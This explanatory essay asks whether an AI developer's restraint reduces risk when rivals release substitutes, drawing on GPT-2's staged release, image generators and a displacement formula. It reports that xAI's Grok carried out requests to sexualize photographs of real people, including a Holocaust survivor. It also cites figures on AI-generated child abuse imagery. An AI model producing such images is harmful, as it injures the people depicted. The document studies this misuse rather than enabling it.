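# Whether one AI developer's restraint limits risk when competitors ship the same capability

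## The argument that someone else will ship it anyway

In March 2024, OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* that it had a tool that could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but would not release it widely for the time being. Startups were already selling their own voice-cloning tools.

AI developers fairly often choose to delay, restrict or withhold a capability they could ship, for safety reasons. This section calls that choice *restraint*. People tend to object that restraint achieves nothing because another company will ship the same thing. Whether that is true depends on the facts of each case. A *substitute* is another product or model good enough for the use that the developer withheld, and *displacement* is when users move from the restrained developer to whoever provides the substitute.

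A developer can show restraint by delaying a launch or by opening a capability to a few people first. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) describes the usual form of limited release, in which a developer gives selected partners access through its own servers, watches for problems, and expands access later. A developer can also release to everyone but add safeguards that make misuse or accidents harder, such as consent checks, refusals or monitoring. The most drastic option is not to build the capability at all. Outsiders rarely hear about that choice, but it has an advantage over the others, because a model that a company has trained and locked away can still leak.

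Rivals also differ in how much control they keep over their models. A large lab usually sells a *hosted model*, which people use through the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use, fix a flaw for everybody at once and cut off an abuser. Many startups do the same, though often with fewer people to do the monitoring and less of a reputation to lose. The weights of an *open-weight model*, the numbers that turn a user's request into an answer, are public. Anyone can download, run and modify the model, including removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025), a survey by 96 experts, notes that Llama 3.1 405B, then among the best open-weight models, fits on a USB stick. Websites that host such a model can delete their copy, which deters casual misuse, but a motivated person will find another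 copy.

### Four premises

For restraint to be pointless, four things have to be true together:

1. The substitute is as good as the capability that the developer withheld.
2. It arrives as soon.
3. The people who would do harm go to it.
4. Restraint changes nothing that rivals, defenders or lawmakers do.

If the substitute is less capable, restraint reduces harm, because some harmful projects fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Developers often can't easily tell whether this is the case. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company often has only its rivals' papers and press releases to judge by, and these may be exaggerated. A company can also be unsure what its own models can do. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold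 for stricter protections. Restraint may reduce risk even when the substitute is equally good, because a bad actor may get more out of two models with different strengths than out of one.

One developer's restraint can give defenders time to prepare. The *lead time* is the gap between when one developer first has a capability and when others can use a substitute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. That is short, but some defenses need only weeks. For instance, AI agents can find unknown flaws in software, and an owner who runs such an agent before attackers have one can patch the flaws first. When a substitute is already on sale, as with voice cloning in 2024, the lead time is zero and restraint gives defenders no extra time.

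The type of harm matters most for the premise that dangerous users will switch to a less restricted model. For deliberate misuse, the pessimists have a good case. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that if even one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious actors can get around the restrictions on all the others. But those actors must know that the unrestricted model exists and be able to switch to it easily, and Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. An attacker may just use the model he has heard of, and he may lack the hardware and skill to move from a hosted model to an open-weight one.

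Accidents differ from deliberate misuse because the user isn't seeking a dangerous product, as when a chatbot gives someone harmful medical advice. This harm grows with the number of people using careless products, so a developer's restraint protects every user who stays with its product, however many alternatives exist.

A developer's choices can also affect how others act. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* describes how OpenAI showed its voice prototype to senior policymakers and discussed the risks with them. This is one way an unreleased product can have an effect, though whether any law resulted is a separate question. Rivals react too. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and at least six of those frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. If companies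 may weaken their safeguards once a competitor has done so, then one company's careless launch gives the others a permission that its restraint would have withheld. The argument therefore partly undermines itself, because the more developers accept that their own conduct changes nothing, the more their conduct affects what others do.

### Glover's chemist

The argument is much older than AI. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it using the example of a scientist considering a job in chemical weapons research. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but adds, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover remarked that a hired killer could say the same, which is a reason to be suspicious of the argument. But Glover was defending consequentialism, the view that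 an act's outcomes decide whether it is right, so he could not dismiss the argument just because it sounds bad. On that view, there is no case for refusing if refusing changes nothing, so he looked for effects that the scientist had overlooked.

Glover found several side effects of a scientist's refusing a weapons research job that someone else would take. The scientist could do useful research instead, which the other applicants might not have done. If he takes the job, the other applicants will probably complain about the shortage of posts and do nothing to discredit weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he slightly lowers its standing among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without hypocrisy. Some side effects feed on themselves, and Glover called these *spirals*. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer want to buy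 it. Safety standards among AI developers could plausibly weaken in the same way.

Glover accepted that side effects don't always decide whether someone should refuse a job. He imagined a scientist with no influence, a large family and hardly any prospect of other work, who might do best to take the job. A refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell would have been quite different. The same presumably goes for companies, since more rivals and lawmakers notice when a leading lab holds something back than when an obscure startup does.

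Glover also had little patience with refusing simply to keep one's hands clean. He called that attitude the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that other people may suffer so that the person refusing can keep clean hands. In the AI case, those people would be anyone harmed through the less careful provider.

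The paper separately discusses harm that many people cause in tiny portions. In its example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later, troubled by conscience, they return, and each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home satisfied that he has hurt no one, but the villagers have again lost their lunch. Glover answered with the *principle of divisibility*, which holds that when a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each counts as a hundredth of that harm rather than as zero.

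The argument about the bandits' beans does not apply to the chemist, though. Each bandit who stays home leaves one more bean in every bowl, but if the chemist turns down the job, someone else takes it and the laboratory is still fully staffed. AI developers can be in either position. A second careless chatbot is like an extra bandit, because it causes accidents in addition to those caused by the first. A second source of hacking advice is closer to the chemist's case when the criminal already has a good one.

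### Marginal risk

In AI policy, *marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what existing alternatives already make possible. Bengio and colleagues report a broad consensus that open releases should be judged by their marginal risk. This test does not always favor the developer. In early studies of chatbots from 2023, people with only the internet found information related to bioweapons about as often as people who also had a chatbot, so the chatbots added little. By contrast, the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion led to a significant increase in sexual images of real people made without their consent.

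Comparing each release only with the latest alternative can lead to what Bengio and colleagues call a "boiling frog" scenario. Each release adds only a little risk, so every developer can defend its own step, but the total climbs to a level nobody would have accepted at the outset. If, hypothetically, each release raised the risk by 5 percent over its predecessor, ten releases would raise it by 63 percent. Bengio and colleagues recommend settling on a tolerable level of risk first and measuring against that. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains that the choice of baseline matters for the same reason. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI or with one that already contains the riskiest available models, and safety policies don't consistently specify which. Better defenses, however, can keep marginal risk low even as models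 improve.

One developer's marginal risk can also be small because the total risk is already very high. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* put each developer's share at a third to a tenth of the total, and a commenter corrected this with an example. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10 percent chance of having made it safe. The overall chance of disaster is 89.28 percent. Without one of the developers it is still 86.4 percent, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Any of the three could truthfully say this about itself, yet if all of them stopped, the risk from this source would be zero. One developer's restraint may therefore achieve little where a limit binding all of them would achieve nearly everything.

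Courts have faced this problem outside AI. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that its own precautions would not have saved him. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable anyway.

### When displacement makes things worse

In the cases considered so far, restraint at worst had no effect. But it can cause harm if it sends people from a careful provider to a careless one. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when it does.

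Suppose a developer withholds N uses of a capability, each with expected harm h. A share d of those uses moves to a rival, where each has expected harm k, and the rest never happen. Without restraint the total harm would have been Nh. With restraint it is Ndk. The change is therefore

N(dk − h)

and restraint backfires when d is greater than h/k. Say the rival is careless enough that k is three times h, which puts the threshold at one third. If 20 percent of the uses move, total harm is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 of what it would have been, a fall of 40 percent. If 50 percent move, it is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it would have been, a rise of 50 percent.

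"Someone else will ship it anyway" describes the special case in which everybody moves to a rival that is exactly as careful, so d is 1, k equals h and harm stays the same. Restraint cannot increase harm when the rival is equally careful, but harm triples if everybody moves to the careless rival. To predict the effect of restraint, one therefore has to know how the rival handles the uses that move to it, as well as whether it exists and how popular it is.

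Counting how many users leave can be badly misleading. Suppose determined fraudsters account for ten of 1,000 withheld uses and for all the harm. If those ten uses move to a competitor and the other 990 do not, d is 1 percent by headcount, but none of the harm has been prevented. It is safer to apply the formula to each group of users separately and add the results.

The form of restraint also matters. Suppose the developer ships the product with safeguards that cut the harm per use by 80 percent but drive 10 percent of uses to the same careless rival. The uses that stay contribute 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of the original harm and those that leave contribute 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, for a total of 0.48. Harm falls by 52 percent, a larger reduction than outright withholding achieved at either rate of displacement. The reduction would be smaller if the uses that left were mostly fraudulent.

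The formula leaves out the benefits that users lose, and it treats d, h and k as fixed, though all three can change. As substitutes improve, d tends to rise, which formal models of delay and racing try to capture. Norms can lower k if rivals copy the restrained developer's safeguards, or raise it if a careless rival prospers and others copy that. Defenses may matter most. Suppose, in the earlier case where half the uses move and total harm rises by 50 percent, that defenders use the delay to halve the harm of every use at the rival. Total harm is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what an immediate launch would have caused, so restraint prevents a quarter of the harm instead of adding to it. This reduction counts as a benefit of restraint only if defenders would not have done the same work just as quickly after an ordinary launch.

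## Text generation: the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next word of a text, using 8 million web pages. Yet it could continue almost any opening in a matching style. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news story featuring a biologist from the University of La Paz. It sometimes made errors, such as describing fires burning under water, and users needed a few tries to get a good passage. On familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the tries were reasonable.

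OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and send spam and phishing messages. Staff had worried about this for months. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews, reports that people told a senior OpenAI employee not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018.

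OpenAI knew that others could rebuild GPT-2. It argued only that withholding the model would reduce the number of organizations that could initially publish a version of it and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

In February OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, or weights. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on November 5, 264 days after the announcement. In May OpenAI named this procedure *staged release* and explained that it would give people time to study each version and watch for harm before the next one arrived.

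### Who rebuilt it

Replicating GPT-2 required data, code and computing power. The data came from public web pages, and OpenAI had published much of the code. Computing power was the main expense, at $25,000 to $50,000 by Shevlane's estimate, but Google was giving it away. Google wanted to sell computing power and to have researchers train large models on its own chips rather than NVIDIA's, and a copy of GPT-2 trained on those chips was good advertising.

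The first person to announce a full-size copy was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich. In June 2019 he said he would publish it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google also gave him free computing worth around $43,000. He told Shevlane that the mystique around GPT-2 was part of the attraction, since it was cooler to build something scary. OpenAI's restraint had thus helped motivate him to copy the model.

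Three OpenAI employees talked to Leahy for about an hour and told him more about possible misuse than the company had published. He still leaned toward release. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of superintelligent AI. Shlegeris granted that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but argued that before anyone built something truly dangerous, researchers needed to get used to letting each other delay a release. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he didn't want to become the famous case of someone who refused to cooperate. He still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2 itself, according to the forum post *The hacker learns to trust*.

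Leahy's copy also turned out to be poor. On one standard test of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model scored 109.47. In his *Addendum* he doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. A commenter on the forum post called his decision purely symbolic for this reason. That seems too harsh, since Leahy believed he could easily fix the model, but he did give up less than he had first thought.

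Nobody dissuaded the next people to replicate GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling. On August 22, they published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. It generally scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training it at about $50,000. According to Shevlane, the students had used $500,000 of free computing, but most of that went on ten attempts, of which the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. The students had emailed GPT-2's developers for technical advice and got no reply, whereas OpenAI was on a call with Leahy within a day of his announcement.

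In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to control. For example, a user could request text in the style of an online forum about conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's lead time was 189 days, from the February announcement to the Brown students' release. Shevlane gives a range of four to seven months and calls the staged release a partial success. For the last 75 days before OpenAI published the full model, anyone could download a rough equivalent. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan to give the community a test case of a complete staged release, but a senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish.

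### Grover and the case for releasing generators

Some researchers thought OpenAI had the defensive argument backwards. In late May 2019, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but trained specifically to write fake news. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), the team tested how well detectors could tell Grover's articles from real ones. The best of the other detectors were right 73 percent of the time, while one built from Grover itself was right 92 percent of the time. They concluded that developers should release strong generators so that defenders can use them.

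The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that not releasing the model was the biggest danger, because researchers would then have no way to respond when adversaries built better ones. But his team held back the largest Grover at first, partly because other researchers considered such models dangerous. It gave the weights to researchers who emailed, after Zellers looked them up on Google. It also published the training code, which the Brown students modified to build their copy of GPT-2. The team therefore shortened OpenAI's lead time even though it had restricted access to its own weights.

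Their detection result is a good reason to give defenders access to a generator, but a weaker reason to give it to everybody. OpenAI later reached a detection rate of about 95 percent on text from the full GPT-2 with a detector built from a different model, RoBERTa. Training that detector required samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had already published about 250,000 from each version in May, when the two largest versions were still private. Their detection rate and OpenAI's come from different tests, so they don't prove that RoBERTa was the better basis for a detector, but they suggest that defenders can get much of the benefit from a model's outputs without its weights.

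Neither detector was good enough to use alone. OpenAI estimated that a deployed system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. Suppose 1 percent of a million posts are machine-written. A detector that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human posts would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones.

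### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group, 72 percent judged its articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a propagandist presumably would. In a later survey, people rated credibility out of 10 and gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more inclined to release it. This argument was about marginal risk, meaning the risk the full model would add to that of the version OpenAI had already released in August.

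Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their purposes, training versions of it to write propaganda for white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether retraining the model made its text harder to detect.

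By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code for this or carried it out. This is weak support for staged release, because OpenAI could not watch every bad actor, and it is hard to tell whether the delay prevented misuse or few people wanted to misuse the model anyway. The second explanation looks more likely, because OpenAI saw no misuse even though the 774-million-parameter version, which was nearly as convincing as the full one, and the Brown students' copy had both been public since August.

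Over the nine months of the staged release, OpenAI learned how persuasive GPT-2's text was and how far detectors fell short, but by the end no defender could reliably filter machine-written text.

### Who followed and who didn't

Several developers matched OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, trained its own GPT-2 and promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, although it thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger of fake news. NVIDIA kept the weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter model private but published the code. Gokaslan thought a high school student with enough money could use that code to train such a model. In early 2020, Google withheld the weights of a chatbot, and Microsoft withheld those of a 17-billion-parameter model.

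The companies that held back had different motives. One Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a large copy first would have been unfair to OpenAI, and that the company expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. A senior OpenAI employee said that NVIDIA was avoiding bad publicity and that Microsoft was concerned about the risks of text generation. He had an interest in believing that OpenAI's example mattered, and Shevlane could not interview the researchers behind the quieter decisions at the largest labs. Still, the restraint spread to companies that disagreed with the reasons for it, as one would expect of a norm.

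The Brown students and Salesforce ignored the norm, and neither consulted OpenAI's policy team before publishing. Shevlane argues that companies can follow such a norm more easily than universities, because managers can block a paper and have lawyers and press officers to worry about the consequences. Salesforce still chose to publish. Its researchers consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, and then argued that scientists' self-imposed moratoriums were not an adequate way to govern misuse.

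GPT-2's influence on later practice is less certain. It is clearest in partner access. OpenAI wrote a legal agreement for sharing the unreleased models and published it so that other organizations could use it. The link to publication guidelines is also fairly direct. In March 2019, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI hosted a dinner on whether labs should check their papers for malicious uses before publishing. The guests didn't agree, but one senior lab manager left keen to explore adding such a check, and OpenAI joined the Partnership's later project on responsible publication.

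The case for hosted interfaces is weaker. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, as a hosted model, and so kept the control it had lost each time it published GPT-2's weights. But a company can also charge for access to a hosted model, so OpenAI might have chosen this arrangement even if it had not been worried about misuse. GPT-3 also cost far more to train than GPT-2, which made it harder for students to copy.

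In 2018, the year before GPT-2's staged release, academics and OpenAI staff had already asked in a report whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. OpenAI also predicted in its charter that year that it would publish less.

### The charge of publicity

Many people thought OpenAI was simply seeking attention. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, reported the day after the announcement that academics were making this charge. His article, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), also set out a case for release without claiming to know the right answer. Other critics mocked the idea that GPT-2 was special. On one test its perplexity was 17.48, against a previous record of 18.3, and a researcher joked on Twitter that an improvement of 0.8 had made it dangerous. By November, The Next Web was treating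 the affair with some amusement, under the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). People still compare newer models to GPT-2, as they did in 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model skilled at hacking.

*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient, replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. OpenAI was worried about how coherent GPT-2's long passages were, and the joke about perplexity doesn't address that.

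Shevlane has a better explanation for the hostility than bad faith. The inventor of a powerful new capability gets both scientific credit and responsibility for the risk, so a lab that warns about its own model can hardly avoid boasting about it. But the critics were partly right about the motive. A senior employee told Shevlane that OpenAI wanted to break symbolically with the habit of publishing everything. OpenAI had also noticed in January that Google was starting to discuss generating long articles, and wanted to shape the debate first. Establishing a public norm requires publicity, so the attention served the stated purpose, but it also made GPT-2 a more attractive target for people like Leahy.

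### GPT-2 seven years later

Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay excerpted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He wrote that someone can be right about a future risk and still be unlikely to get the timing right, which he considered a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies. He still supported the original recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

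Willison (2026) quotes a developer who said that, by January 2026, training a model that outscored GPT-2 on a combined set of 22 tests took about three hours and cost about $73. The developer estimated that training GPT-2 seven years earlier had cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. A hobbyist can now afford to train such a model, which the Brown students needed a corporate sponsor to do, so withholding GPT-2 could only have postponed its misuse.

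Harm from AI-written text in 2025 and 2026 is poor evidence about whether the delay was worthwhile. Anyone who wants to write fake news or phishing messages today can use far better models, and would have them whether OpenAI had published GPT-2 in February or November 2019. Such harm is more relevant to OpenAI's forecast, in its final release announcement, that misuse would become more likely as text generators grew more reliable and coherent. That forecast implies that the danger lay mainly in GPT-2's successors.

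## Image generation: restricted models and the providers that allowed what they refused

By the summer of 2022, three developers had models that could turn a written description into a convincing picture. OpenAI and Google both worried that people would use fake pictures to deceive or harass others. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers, admitted users slowly and refused some of their requests. Google published a paper about Imagen but kept the model private. Stability AI, a startup, put the weights of Stable Diffusion online for anyone to download. The misuse that OpenAI and Google had feared came within weeks of that release, whereas OpenAI had found little sign of the misuse it feared from GPT-2.

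### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI had been careful with image generators before. In December 2021, *GLIDE* (2021) described a 3.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model, but the company released only a smaller version trained on filtered data. It released no weights for DALL-E 2. About 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people got access in the spring of 2022. In May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), the company started admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, and on July 20 it began inviting a million. Even then, Michigan Public (2022) reported that it was unclear whether the general public would ever get access.

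OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists the content rules that applied in July to people who had access. Users could not upload photographs with realistic faces or ask for pictures of public figures, and OpenAI also banned violent, sexual and political images. It had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, so the model had less to draw on if a request got past the filters. OpenAI had already loosened one rule in June, when it started letting users share realistic faces that did not belong to real people, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) reported.

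Google announced Imagen in May 2022. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reported that human judges preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration, partly because of the risk of misuse and partly because of the training data. Nearly half of the training pictures came from LAION-400M, a public collection in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Imagen also tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

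Imagen was worse at depicting people in general. Judges asked to pick the more photorealistic of two pictures chose Imagen's over the original about 39 percent of the time, and about 44 percent when no people appeared. A score of 50 percent would mean that Imagen's pictures looked as real as the originals. Google was therefore holding back an unfinished model, which presumably made the decision easier.

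Stability AI moved much faster. By mid-August it had given Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) dates the public release to August 22. This release was also staged, but researchers had the model for only about two weeks before the public did, hardly enough time to study it and act on the results.

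Stable Diffusion ran on a graphics card with 6.9 gigabytes of memory, so a good home computer could run it. It came with a classifier that removed unwanted pictures, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users they could readily adjust the classifier. The license made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally.

OpenAI's lead lasted about four months, counting from DALL-E 2's first preview in April, and Google's lasted about three. OpenAI's lead with GPT-2 had lasted just over six months. Stability's substitute was also easier to use than the Brown students' copy of GPT-2, because people could use it on the company's website without installing anything.

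OpenAI had foreseen part of this, acknowledging in its risk document for DALL-E 2 that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest in similar technology by showing what was possible (quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database). A waiting list doesn't prevent that, since a rival only needs to see the pictures. It is hard to tell how much DALL-E 2 spurred Stability AI. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* explains that the model built on earlier research at LMU Munich. Something like it would therefore probably have appeared anyway.

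### Why OpenAI dropped the waiting list

On September 28, 2022, 37 days after Stability publicly released Stable Diffusion, OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to anyone who signed up (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator*, 2022). About a week earlier, it had dropped its ban on uploading faces. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Stable Diffusion pushed OpenAI to make these changes.

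OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) instead credited what the company had learned from real users, which had allowed it to build stronger filters and better ways of detecting misuse, and did not mention any rival. OpenAI gave much the same reason for allowing faces, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022). Verdict (2022), however, called the change controversial and discussed it in the context of growing competition from the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, both of which restricted users less.

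The timetable partly supports OpenAI. It had gone from 200 users to adding 1,000 a week to a million users before Stability released anything to the public, and 1.5 million people were already using DALL-E 2 when the waiting list ended. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DALL·E Mini Won—But Now OpenAI Is About to Open DALL·E 2* reported that, before the July expansion, OpenAI had also asked its testers what price per prompt they would consider too expensive and what would be a bargain, which suggests it was already planning to sell to a lot of people.

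Private messages that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest otherwise. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published texts from 2022 in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained that the company's open-source plans did not go far enough to "really hurt" Stability. Mira Murati, another OpenAI leader, wanted to get the company's technology to as many people as possible, partly to keep its lead. But she objected to rushing something out within a couple of weeks, whatever the consequences, in response to Stability's upcoming open-source release of a similar model.

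On October 1, three days after the waiting list ended, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board in an email that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wanted to do this before Stability or someone else did. He thought it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. This is an unusual version of the argument that someone else will ship it anyway, because the company would ship first to deter others.

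Neither the texts nor the email mentions DALL-E by name, so they don't prove that Stable Diffusion ended the waiting list. But they show that OpenAI's leaders were treating Stability's releases as a reason to make their own, in the same year and in one case the same week. OpenAI would most likely have opened DALL-E 2 eventually, and Stable Diffusion probably brought the date forward. Lifting the ban on face uploads looks more like a real reversal, since in July OpenAI had still presented the ban as a protection against deception.

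OpenAI stopped limiting who could use the model but kept its bans on sexual and violent pictures. The bans probably drove away few paying customers, whereas nobody on the waiting list could use the model at all.

### Which models offenders use

Sexual images appeared almost immediately, and by September 2022 Verdict described fake pornography as a staple of Stable Diffusion and other alternatives to DALL-E 2. Some of the most detailed evidence on which models people use to make sexual images of children comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that works to get such material removed and whose analysts have legal permission to view it.

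Analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). The growth rate depends heavily on what one counts. The total rose by 14 percent over 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of reports containing such material rose by 154 percent, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

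The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that the video count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It adds that far more open-source video models became available in 2025. The figures are therefore good evidence that the problem is getting worse, but they don't reliably show how fast.

The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders because they run on the offender's own machine, where nobody moderates the requests. Offenders also retrain these models on pictures of particular children. On one dark web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 such customized models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims and child actors. These are small files that work offline and are easy to pass on.

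Hosted models have little appeal for these offenders. Analysts saw them warn each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, the image generator from Elon Musk's xAI, and some forums ban members who try them. The offenders fear that the company will keep records and that someone will identify them. The displacement formula therefore hardly applies to this group. They would not have sent their requests to DALL-E 2 even without its rules, so those rules neither prevented their crimes nor drove them elsewhere. Their fear of being identified also suggests that monitoring deters them more than refusals do.

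Developers who publish weights have the most influence over such offenders. They can remove sexual images from the training data or withhold a model, but only before they release the weights. Developers of closed models have less direct influence. The IWF cites estimates that open-source models trail commercial ones by several months and warns that the gap is narrowing, so offenders can expect to have the capabilities of today's hosted models within months.

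Many people who make sexual images think less carefully about getting caught than the users of these forums do. The IWF also describes cases involving "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or circulated the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, people shared thousands of sexual deepfakes through coordinated Telegram groups. The abuse reached more than 200 schools and universities, and over 80 percent of the people police arrested were teenagers. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate will mostly use whatever is easy, so what popular products allow matters a great deal in such cases.

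### Grok

In the winter of 2025–26, xAI, a large developer, allowed image edits that its rivals refused. According to The Independent, users of Musk's social network X got a feature on December 29 that let them alter photographs of real people with xAI's chatbot, Grok. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) quotes prompts such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". Users did not need to trick the model. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok accepted a request to put a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor.

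The best-known estimate of how many sexualized images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days, and used AI to help classify the sample. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, were sexualized, which scales up to about three million. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

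A sample of 20,000 is large enough to make the first figure quite precise, apart from classification errors. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and a few misjudged ages would move it further.

How the CCDH defined a sexualized image matters more than how it sampled. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the CCDH did not assess whether the people pictured had consented to the edits, so three million is not a count of victims. The detection company Copyleaks looked specifically for nonconsensual images on December 31 and found roughly one a minute in the posts it observed, an estimate it called conservative. The CCDH's total averages 190 sexualized images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated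 3 million sexualized images*. The estimates differ partly because the two groups used different definitions and partly because they could see different amounts of Grok's output. The number of people harmed could lie almost anywhere in between.

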